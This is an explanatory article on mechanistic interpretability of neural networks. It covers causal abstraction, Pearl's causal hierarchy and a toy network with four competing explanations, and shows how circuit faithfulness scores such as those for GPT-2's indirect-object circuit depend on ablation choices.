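# Which questions a mechanistic explanation of a neural network can answer, and how scoring methods test this

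## What does it mean for an explanation of a network to answer a question?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the program performs some task well. People can learn almost nothing about how the program works by inspecting its weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how it works. Researchers study the inside of a trained network and describe what they find as a simpler model, often a short algorithm together with a claim about which parts of the network carry out which steps.

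An explanation of a network may correctly predict its output for every input and still misstate what an internal part depends on, or what would have happened if that part had been different. Calling an explanation correct is therefore incomplete unless we say which questions it answers correctly. Researchers have several methods for scoring explanations, and each tests them on only some kinds of question. To see which kinds, we first need to say what a question about a network is and how a simplified model can answer it.

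### Networks as causal models

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones, so the computation forms a graph, with an arrow from each component to the components that use its output. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have larger components. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time. A component's activation is its value on a given input. Researchers choose what to treat as one component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that work with single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or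 directions that cut across many neurons, and argues that the choice affects what a study finds.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small case. An input X goes into a first layer, H1 = f1(X). A second layer reads the first, H2 = f2(H1), and the output is Y = f3(H2). Nothing in these equations is random: fix the input, and every activation and the output follow. (A chatbot's replies vary because the software around the network draws each word at random from the probabilities that the network supplies.)

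Equations like these also make up a deterministic causal model. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define such a model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that sets its value from those of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first changes the second while all other variables are held at some setting. A network fits this definition as it stands. It is also unusually convenient to study because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and alter every variable in it with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. A network's weights and code are in one sense already a complete causal explanation of it, but they are far too detailed for a person to learn much from them.

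An intervention sets a component to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. In the causal model, this replaces the component's mechanism with a constant. An ablation is an intervention that aims to remove the information a component carries. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its value with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement changes which components appear important. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers using zero generally unprincipled, except for components whose default value is zero.

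Replacing a component's activation with its value from another input is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Mueller illustrates it with subject-verb agreement. We run a language model on "The managers" and record one component's activation. We then run the model on "The manager", but replace that component's activation with the recorded one. If this makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely, the component has some influence on whether the verb is singular or plural.

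The same operation can test an explanation if we perform it in both the network and the simpler model. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Someone proposes that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third, and that an internal state L3 holds the intermediate sum. On the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On the input 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If that 9 replaces the 4 in the first calculation, the proposed algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also outputs 14 on 1, 3, 5 when L3 is set to the value it had on 4, 5, 6, that is one piece of evidence that L3 holds the intermediate sum.

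Much of the field's work is a search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers hypothesize carry out a given task. Mueller's definition requires only that the subset play a causal role in the task, while the stricter definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires that the subset be able to reproduce the network's input-output behaviour on its own.

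### Abstraction relative to a set of queries

An explanation has to leave things out, or it would be no simpler than the network. In *Public Static*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) describes when leaving things out does no harm. He starts with a low-level model, which is a detailed description of a system, and a set of queries, which are questions about that system. A query is any statement to which the low-level model assigns a probability, so the account also covers uncertain predictions. A high-level model keeps only the information relevant to the chosen queries. It is a good abstraction for those queries if it gives the same answers as the low-level model.

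One of Wentworth's examples is a street map of New York, where the low-level model is the physical city. The map omits street widths, potholes, water mains and building fronts. It is still reliable for questions about how to walk from Times Square to Central Park, or whether the Met is less than a mile from the Hudson, but it is useless for a question about potholes. Similarly, the temperature, volume and number of particles of a gas are enough to predict its pressure, but not to locate any single molecule.

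For a neural network, the low-level model is the network and the high-level model is the explanation. A query is any well-defined question about the network that someone could try to answer using the explanation. The network determines the right answer, which one can always find by running it, with or without an intervention.

Wentworth sees a kind of cheating in this scheme. In the street map example, the set of queries was simply everything one can deduce from a street map. If we can choose the queries after seeing the map, anything counts as a map of anything. For example, a list of fire hydrants by colour is a flawless map of New York for queries about hydrant colours. An interpretability researcher could likewise defend any explanation by saying that it never covered the questions it gets wrong. The definition lacks an efficient way to know which queries the high-level model answers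 correctly without working out each answer in the low-level model.

Wentworth's remedy is to ask only about things that are far away. Suppose that whatever a variable X does to some distant variable Y, it does through many noisy variables in between. The noise destroys the fine detail of X, and only a summary f(X) gets through:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who knows the summary of X can predict Y as well as someone who knows X in full, unless Y is X itself or a variable close to it. We therefore know in advance which questions the summary can answer. For example, when a person types 4+3 into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor affect anything more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. Knowing that the computer adds the numbers is enough to predict what will appear on the screen.

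*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, an earlier post by Wentworth, allows closeness to be in space, in time or in a graph of dependencies, depending on the application. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, argued to Wentworth that abstractions also depend on what the observer cares about. In Soto's example, pressure is useful only to observers who care about large-scale patterns, and not to someone who cares about one particle's exact position. Wentworth replied that the usual variables would be the natural ones even for that person, because they summarize almost everything that the gas's earlier state reveals about its later state, as long as the two times are not too close together. Soto is still partly right, because predicting where the particle will be a moment from now requires knowing where it is now, which the pressure doesn't reveal.

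### Distance in a network without noise

The argument from far-away variables relies on noise, and a network's computation has none. In *Research agenda*, Jenner (2023) makes this objection about computations in general, arguing that if we know a deterministic computation in full, nothing in it erases low-level details over a distance, although some deeper version of the idea may still apply.

A similar theorem now exists for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never lead a transformer to predict the next word from exactly the same internal state, and that training by gradient descent preserves this property. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six language models. They also built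 an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. The property can fail, for instance when engineers round the numbers coarsely to save memory (quantisation) or give two words identical starting vectors. Usually, though, the network's final state still contains the fine detail of the input.

A network's state can contain detail that makes no difference to a given question. A great many final states share the same most probable next word, so the answer to a question about that word does not depend on which of them occurred. The detail drops out because many states lead to one answer, even without noise. Wentworth treats such cases separately, as exact abstraction. The standard example is a function in a computer program. The rest of the program depends only on what the function returns for each input, so a programmer can sort a list with any procedure that returns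 the sorted list. Exact abstraction relies on a sharp boundary between the inside of the function and everything else, with no noisy intermediaries or notion of "far away". Wentworth adds that in deterministic problems, an abstraction has to do little more than predict the results of interventions, which include supplying an input.

Distance inside a network is the number of steps between the two things that a query connects. A query about the output that follows from an input spans the whole graph, while a query about how one neuron depends on the neurons that feed it spans a single step. Many different mechanisms give the same answer to the long-range query, just as different sorting programs can return the same sorted list. This is convenient for someone who only wants the list, but it makes the list weak evidence of how the program sorts.

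A separate question is whether an explanation holds on inputs that differ from the ones researchers tested it on. An explanation may describe every step correctly on one collection of sentences and fail on another because the network works differently there. Jenner imagines a network with a part that detects trees. If the inputs are pure static rather than scenes with trees, it is much less clear that "tree detector" is a sensible description of that part. Mueller and colleagues observe that few studies measure how broadly an explanation holds, since this requires examples from outside the original data, which researchers may have to collect carefully.

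### A toy network and four explanations

A network small enough to check by hand shows how explanations can agree about the output and disagree about the inside. It takes two input bits, a and b, and the four possible inputs are equally likely. Four components read the inputs:

h1 = a, h2 = a, h3 = b, h4 = a XOR b

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is

y = (h1 OR h2) AND h3

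Nothing uses h4 as an input, and a single neuron could compute this output by adding h1, h2 and twice h3 and returning 1 when the total is at least 3.

| a, b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Now take four explanations of this network.

- E1: y = a AND b. It contains no claim about the inside.
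- E2: y = h1 AND h3, where h1 = a and h3 = b, and h2 is irrelevant.
- E3: y = (h1 OR h2) AND h3, where h1 and h2 both equal a, and h3 = b.
- E4: everything in E3, plus the false claim that h4 computes a OR b.

All four explanations give the same answer to any question about the network's output on an ordinary input. The network outputs 1 only on (1,1), as E1 predicts. In E2, h1 copies a and h3 copies b, so h1 AND h3 equals a AND b. In E3 and E4, h1 OR h2 is a OR a, which equals a, so the formula also reduces to a AND b.

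More test inputs would not help to choose between them, because all four have been tested. Testing only (0,0) and (1,1) would also have let "y = a" pass, even though it fails on (1,0). Testing all four inputs rules out that kind of error, but it doesn't rule out errors about how the network computes its output. An intervention reveals one. If we give the network the input (1,1) and set h1 to 0, h2 is still 1, so the network computes (0 OR 1) AND 1 and outputs 1. E2 predicts 0 AND 1, which is 0.

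| | Outputs on the four inputs | Output on (1,1) with h1 set to 0 | Value of h4 on (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no answer | no answer |
| E2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | no answer |
| E3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | no answer |
| E4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |

E2 is wrong about h2. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, h2 is a parent of y, because changing h2 changes the output when h1 is 0 and h3 is 1. The mistake is easy to make because setting h2 to 0 doesn't change the output on any of the four inputs, since h1 still carries a. Setting only h1 to 0 has no effect either, and the output changes only when both are set to 0. Mueller calls this situation overdetermination and argues that the usual interventions systematically miss such causes. Even the strict definition of a circuit does not settle whether to include h2, since h1 and h3 can reproduce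 the network's behaviour without h2, and h2 and h3 can do so without h1.

Trained language models contain something similar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, the effect of another layer grew and compensated. In the toy network, by contrast, h2 does exactly what it did before. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in real models is also less of a reaction than it seems. In four language models judging whether statements were true or false, they found one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and gradually turned down the signal in those neurons. Of 81 internal directions further downstream, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to the signal. No backup switched on, and most of the 68 had been opposing the verdict all along and opposed it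 less as the signal weakened.

E2 is false as written, but it holds as a claim about the signal for a, wherever the network keeps it. On every real input h1 and h2 agree, so h1 is never 0 while h2 is 1 unless somebody forces it. One can restrict the test to states where the two agree by setting them together. With both at 0, the network outputs 0 on (1,1), which is what E2 predicts for h1. Wentworth makes a similar allowance for fluids. Nobody expects fluid dynamics to hold after someone has pushed all the molecules in a region into one corner, and one can restrict the test to arrangements of molecules that fit the high-level description. The difference between the two readings of E2 matters in practice, because an engineer who trusted E2 as written and disabled h1 to stop the network from ever outputting 1 would find that it still did.

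E4 gets this intervention right, and its error is harder to find. XOR and OR differ only on the input (1,1), where h4 is 0 and a OR b is 1. Because nothing reads h4, only a query about h4 itself can reveal the error, and no query about the output can, whatever interventions it includes.

Researchers run into questions about components in the middle of a network. Mueller describes one from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. Samuel Marks and colleagues had mapped a circuit for this behaviour by finding which components affect the output. The circuit included a component in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into that component, so it didn't show how the network computes it. Mueller reran the same method with the component's activation as the target instead of the output. This revealed a chain from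 detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. It also showed that the component responds mainly to numbers, and less to other ordered lists. Mueller does not recommend asking this about every component, because a graph of all the local dependencies would be too large to interpret.

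## How are the classes of question defined, and does answering one entail answering another?

For the toy network, explanation E2 gave the wrong output after a change to h1, and explanation E4 gave the wrong value for h4, which has no influence on the output. Queries differ in where we look for the answer, such as the output or h4. They also differ, independently, in whether we ask what happens, what would happen after a change, or what would have happened on a run that has already taken place.

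### Two ways to sort queries

We can look for the answer at the final output or at the next component, in which case the query is local.

The other way of sorting comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets out three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that we have seen x? What does a symptom tell us about a disease?
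- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if we set X to x? If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): given that we in fact saw x′ and y′, how likely is it that Y would have been y had X been x? I took an aspirin and my headache went. Would it have gone anyway?

*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) describes a hierarchy of queries in which each level requires more detailed information than the one below.

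The three levels can give very different impressions of the same facts. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps those patients and harms everyone else, and doctors try to give it to people with a symptom that only resistant patients show. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2%.

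Crossing the two ways of sorting gives six cells. Here is one query about the toy network for each.

| | Answer read at the final output | Answer read at the next component (local queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Input-output query: what is y on (1,1)? Answer: 1 | What is h4 on (1,1)? Answer: 0 |
| Intervention | Interventional query: if we set h1 to 0 on all four inputs, how often is y 1? Answer: once in four | If we hold a at 1 and let b vary, how often is h4 1? Answer: half the time |
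| Counterfactual | Counterfactual query: y was 1 on (1,1). What would it have been had h1 been 0? Answer: 1 | h4 was 0 on (1,1). What would it have been had a been 0? Answer: 1 |

The query can stay at the level of association even if supplying an input is itself an intervention, as Wentworth holds. Nothing inside the network causes its input, so the answer is the same whether we wait for (1,1) to turn up or supply it ourselves. The columns also overlap in a network this shallow. Since y is computed directly from h1, h2 and h3, a question about how y depends on those three belongs in both columns.

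Correct answers to the questions in the local column can together entail correct answers about the output. If an explanation correctly describes how every component depends on the components that feed it, for every combination of values those could take, we can chain the steps together and work out the output under any intervention. The explanation must cover every combination, including those that never occur on ordinary runs. E2's rule y = h1 AND h3 describes the last step correctly for all the combinations that do occur, but fails when we force a new one. Correct answers about the output don't entail correct local answers, as E4 showed.

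Even within one cell, some answers leave others open. For a single case u, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, write the effect of changing X from x′ to x as

Y_x(u) − Y_x′(u)

which is the outcome with X at x minus the outcome with X at x′. They point out that when rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, each has an effect of zero by this measure, and they extend it to sets of variables changed together. The same goes for h1 and h2 on (1,1), so a list of correct answers about single components would not tell us what happens when both change.

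### What answers at one level leave open

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, and a model that can answer interventional questions can also answer questions of association if we leave out the intervention. Pearl's note adds that the reverse does not hold.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. If we draw a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that the answers at one level determine all the answers at a higher level. Associations never determine all the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same associations but different effects of interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses topology to prove a related result, that causal inference without substantive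 assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of models.

E2 and E3 are a pair of this kind. On ordinary runs they predict the same frequencies for every combination of a, b, h1, h3 and y, but they predict different outputs when we set h1 to 0.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, produced the same situation in trained networks. Their images showed three coloured handwritten digits, and the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels for 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels differ from shape-based ones. They also proved that more images of the original kind cannot remove the ambiguity,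 because such images never contain the combinations of shape and hue that would resolve it.

The proposed remedy starts with a list of candidate explanations and repeatedly runs an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, until no intervention within a chosen limit can separate them. This took 13.6 interventions per image on average. If the true explanation is on the list, every remaining candidate is guaranteed to match the network on all interventions within that limit. If it isn't, this guarantee can fail without any sign. It failed for networks that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on, though twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these failures.

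Knowing the effects of interventions is not always enough to answer counterfactual questions, as an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. They compare two models of a medical treatment. In the first, the treatment does nothing, and half the patients survive regardless. In the second, half the patients survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. A randomised trial cannot distinguish the models, because under both, half the treated group and half the untreated group survive. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it under the first model and lived under the second.

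Averaging can hide an effect in the toy network too. There, h4 is a XOR b, so changing a flips h4 on every input. Suppose someone claims that h4 copies b, and we test this by holding a at 1, then at 0, and counting how often h4 is 1 as b varies. The flips cancel in the average, so h4 is 1 half the time in both cases. This is what the claim predicts, and a seems to have no effect on h4.

We would have caught this error by looking at one input at a time, and with a network, unlike a patient, we can rerun the same input under a different intervention. A trained network is a causal model whose equations are all known, so we can use it to answer questions at every level directly. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe an exception to their theorem, in which Y copies X with no randomness of its own and interventions do determine the counterfactuals. The same reasoning extends to a network whose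 inputs and components are all recorded. If we fix everything that feeds a component, the component takes the same value every time, so a complete set of interventions would reveal its function. We can then answer the table's counterfactual query about y by supplying (1,1), setting h1 to 0 and reading y. Whether such a run can verify a claim about one prompt to a language model is a harder question. For networks, then, the gap between intervention and counterfactual arises when a test keeps only an average of its results over inputs.

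### Writing the allowed interventions into the definition

If an explanation can be right about some interventions and wrong about others, a definition of a correct explanation has to specify which ones count. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, do this by making a set of allowed interventions part of the causal model, alongside its variables and equations. The allowed interventions are just those "that we care about for some reason or other". A high-level model M_H is then an abstraction of a low-level model M_L only if, for every input u and every allowed intervention i,

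τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model reaches on input u under intervention i. The alignment map τ translates low-level states into high-level ones, τ_U translates inputs, and ω translates interventions. We can run the network under the intervention and translate the resulting state, or we can translate the input and the intervention first and then run the high-level model. The equation requires both procedures to give the same high-level state. This relation is called causal abstraction.

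A definition of this kind is only as strict as its set of interventions. Beckers and Halpern show this with an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, which requires agreement only on average over a given distribution of inputs. Under that definition, two unrelated models count as abstractions of each other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, each model has a single input that ever occurs, and the translation in each direction sends every state of one model to the one state that occurs in the other.

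Beckers and Halpern therefore require agreement on every input, and they require τ to reach every high-level state. They also don't allow ω to be chosen freely. As Wentworth explains in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of their paper, the translation of states already suggests how to translate interventions. An intervention restricts the low-level model to certain states, which τ translates into a set of high-level states. If that set contains exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then the intervention's high-level counterpart is to set those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart, and the allowed set must exclude it.

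Some interventions have a counterpart by this rule and still break the equation. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model by its kinetic and potential energy. With the mass set to 2, every combination of energies is still possible given a suitable velocity and height, so the rule translates the intervention as doing nothing. But if velocity, height and mass all start at 1, setting the mass to 2 doubles the energies from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62. Beckers and Halpern keep the abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities at once. They also define strong abstraction, which requires every high-level intervention to be allowed, but consider it too strict for some applications.

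E2 needs a similar restriction. Suppose τ keeps h1, h3 and y and drops the rest. E2 is then an abstraction of the network if the allowed interventions always give h1 and h2 the same value, but not if they include setting h1 alone to 0. Saying only that E2 "is a causal abstraction of the network" therefore leaves unclear which interventions are allowed.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes the allowed sets as a way to keep only the interventions that can be abstracted. This restriction is reasonable for mass and energy, but it also lets a researcher drop any intervention that an explanation gets wrong, which is the kind of cheating Wentworth noticed with street maps.

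### Agreement one query at a time

A finer-grained approach is to compare the two models on each query separately. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, work this way. If Q is a query about the low-level model and τ(Q) is its translation, the high-level model is consistent for Q when

Q^(M_L) = τ(Q)^(M_H)

that is, when the low-level model's answer to the query equals the high-level model's answer to the translated query. A model can be an abstraction for one causal effect and for nothing else, or for every query at one of Pearl's levels.

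E2 is consistent in this sense for all associations among the variables it mentions. It is also consistent for setting h1 to 1, since the output then equals b in both the network and the explanation, but not for setting h1 to 0. So an explanation can be right about one intervention on a component and wrong about another on the same component.

All of this assumes that the translated query has a single right answer. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give a case where it doesn't. An insurance claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plan 1, 0.1 under plan 2 and 0.9 under plan 3. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, plan 3 is expensive, and an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. The low-level model then has two answers, 0.9 and 0.1, for how likely a claim is to succeed if we give someone a cheap plan. A high-level model with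 one number for "cheap" must disagree with at least one of them.

Earlier definitions rule such cases out by assuming what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. The condition is hard to verify when the true model is unknown, and methods that compress data are likely to violate it because some of the information they discard may affect the outcome.

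Their alternative, projected abstraction, treats the high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level interventions that match it:

P(σ = x) = P(x | τ(x) = x_H, parents of X)

The low-level intervention σ takes the value x with the probability that x would have had anyway, given that it translates to the high-level value x_H and given the variables that feed X. Company 1 sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so its cheap plans are plan 1 in 80% of cases. For its customers, a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Company 2 has the opposite proportions, and the result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The model makes the two companies equally common, which gives 0.5 overall. (The paper prints 0.596, using weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that do not match its own model.)

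With interventions defined like this, Xia and Bareinboim prove that they can build, from any fully known low-level model, a high-level model that is consistent for every high-level query, including counterfactual ones. In the low-level model, the company affects the claim only through the choice of plan, but in the high-level model the company still matters after we fix the plan as "cheap", because it carries information about which cheap plan the customer probably has. The high-level model therefore needs a direct arrow from company to claim, which the low-level model does not have. The arrow is needed to answer queries about the outcome correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as an answer to a local query about what the claim directly depends on.

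The answer to the high-level query now also depends on the rule for choosing low-level interventions, or intervention distribution. The toy network shows how much this can matter. Suppose an explanation combines h1 and h2 into one variable, A = h1 AND h2, and claims that y = A AND h3. On the input (1,1), we want to set A to 0. Three settings of the pair (h1, h2) would do:

| Setting of (h1, h2) | Value of A | Network's output on (1,1) | Explanation's output |
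|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we choose among the three at random, the explanation is wrong two times in three. If we instead copy both values from another input, as in an interchange intervention on the pair, we only get (0,0) or (1,1), since h1 and h2 always agree on real inputs. Setting A to 0 then means setting the pair to (0,0), and the explanation is always right. Xia and Bareinboim's formula doesn't help here, because the network never produces A = 0 by itself when a is 1, so there are no natural probabilities to copy.

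### Models that come with their queries

A recent account makes the set of queries an explicit part of what an abstraction relates. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, had independently developed a similar treatment for a narrower class of cases. For Lorenz and Tull, a query is a process that takes certain inputs to certain outputs, and each model comes with a set of queries that it can answer. An abstraction pairs high-level queries with low-level ones so that, for every pair,

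τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X

The symbol ∘ means "after". Answering the low-level query Q_L and then translating the answer gives the same result as translating the inputs and then answering the high-level query Q_H. The equation has the same form as Beckers and Halpern's, but Q can be any kind of question.

Lorenz and Tull define sets of input-output queries, interventions, interchange interventions and counterfactuals, and each set yields its own notion of abstraction. They suggest that interchange queries may be the more natural choice for neural networks, because they set components only to values that the network produces. They place interchange interventions, like other interventions, at the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

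They also distinguish two directions for pairing queries. If a query leaves the value open ("set A to some value"), each high-level query can be paired with one low-level query. If it specifies the value ("set A to 0"), there may be many low-level versions, so the pairing goes from each low-level query to at most one high-level query. The equation must then hold for every low-level query that has a partner. The insurance example fails this test because plans 1 and 2 both translate to "cheap" but have different effects. It would pass if we left plan 2 without a partner, which the definition allows as long as every high-level query has at least one partner.

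A query in this framework also specifies which variables are its outputs, and this choice accounts for the difference between the two columns of the table. E4 satisfies the equation for every intervention if y is the only output, but if h4 is also an output, E4 fails on (1,1) even without an intervention.

Lorenz and Tull go on to define a stricter relation, component-level abstraction, which applies the equation to each part of the high-level model as well as to its queries. Every high-level mechanism c must match some arrangement π(c) of low-level mechanisms:

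c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c)

A stricter condition requires that translating a mechanism's inputs and then applying the high-level mechanism give the same result as running the corresponding part of the network and then translating its output. E4's mechanism for h4 fails this condition, whether or not anything reads h4. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

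## What question does a circuit faithfulness score answer?

Component-level abstraction requires matching every mechanism in an explanation to a part of the network, which is a lot of work. Researchers who propose a circuit usually run a simpler test. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run what is left on a set of inputs, and compute a faithfulness score by comparing its outputs with the whole network's.

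### How researchers compute the score

The most studied example is a circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed for the language model GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

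To score the circuit, they first ran the whole model on many such prompts and recorded its logits for the two names. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The gap between the two logits measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. They then replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with an average, ran the model again and measured the new gap. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the result as a percentage, the logit difference recovered:

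100 × (F(x)_correct − F(x)_incorrect) / (M(x)_correct − M(x)_incorrect)

M(x) is the whole model's logits on prompt x, and F(x) is its logits when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the whole model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the circuit scored 87%.

A score of 100% means that the circuit favors the right name as strongly as the whole model does, and a negative score means that it favors the wrong name. Scores can exceed 100% because some heads in GPT-2 make the right name less likely, and a circuit without them can favor that name more strongly than the whole model does.

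The 87% applies only to attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running during the test. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Six choices

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make before computing such a score.

| Choice | Options | The original test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: what counts as one component | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, neurons, or finer features | Attention heads |
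| Component type: what the ablation replaces | A node (a component's output, for everything that reads it), an edge (that output, for one reader only), or a branch (a whole path from input to output) | Nodes |
| Ablation value | Zero, an average, the value on another input, or random noise | An average |
| Token positions | Every position in the text, or only some | Specific positions |
| Direction | Start from a normal run and remove information, or start from a corrupted run and restore it | Remove |
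| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

Branches require an unrolled copy of the network's graph, as in causal scrubbing. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and each used a different combination of these choices.

Direction and set together determine which result counts as good. The researcher pairs each clean prompt, which calls for the behaviour, with a similar corrupt prompt that calls for a different answer. The choices of direction and set give four possible tests, which the last column of the table below applies to explanation E2 of the toy network. The clean input is (1,1), for which the network outputs 1, and the corrupt input is (0,1), for which it outputs 0. E2's circuit consists of h1 and h3, and "the rest" is h2 and h4.

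| Target | Run on | Replace | Result for E2's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy performance | Clean input | The circuit, with corrupt values | Output stays 1: fails |
| Restore performance | Corrupt input | The circuit, with clean values | Output becomes 1: passes |
| Maintain performance | Clean input | The rest, with corrupt values | Output stays 1: passes |
| Maintain inefficacy | Corrupt input | The rest, with clean values | Output becomes 1: fails |

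A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without help from the rest of the network, and necessary if the network can't produce the behaviour without it. Experiments that try to restore or maintain performance test sufficiency, while those that try to destroy performance or maintain inefficacy test necessity. E2's circuit is sufficient here but not necessary, because h2 also carries a.

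These results depend on the corrupt input. If it is (0,0) instead of (0,1), E2's circuit passes all four tests. Corrupting b as well sets h3 to 0, and h3 has no backup, so the output falls to 0 whatever the value of h2.

In the toy network the two sufficiency tests always agree, because no component feeds another before the output, but in a deeper network they can differ. In the first test, we run the clean prompt and replace every edge outside the circuit, so clean information can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, we run the corrupt prompt and restore the circuit's components to their clean values. Miller and colleagues point out that these clean values also leave the components along edges outside the circuit.

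### The same circuit under other choices

In 2024, Miller and colleagues rescored the indirect-object circuit using other reasonable combinations of ablation choices. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with values from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which specified both edges and token positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

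Smaller details affected the score too. It was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the whole model's. Suppose the whole model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit as well.

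Miller and colleagues also found that this circuit's scores varied widely between prompts when they kept the method fixed. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts. They found similar variation for a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small transformer.

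### What each kind of ablation removes

Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including whatever is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with averages instead, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a fixed starting point. They averaged over prompts with the same sentence templates but three unrelated names, so the average retains the grammar the prompts share but loses the information about which name occurs twice.

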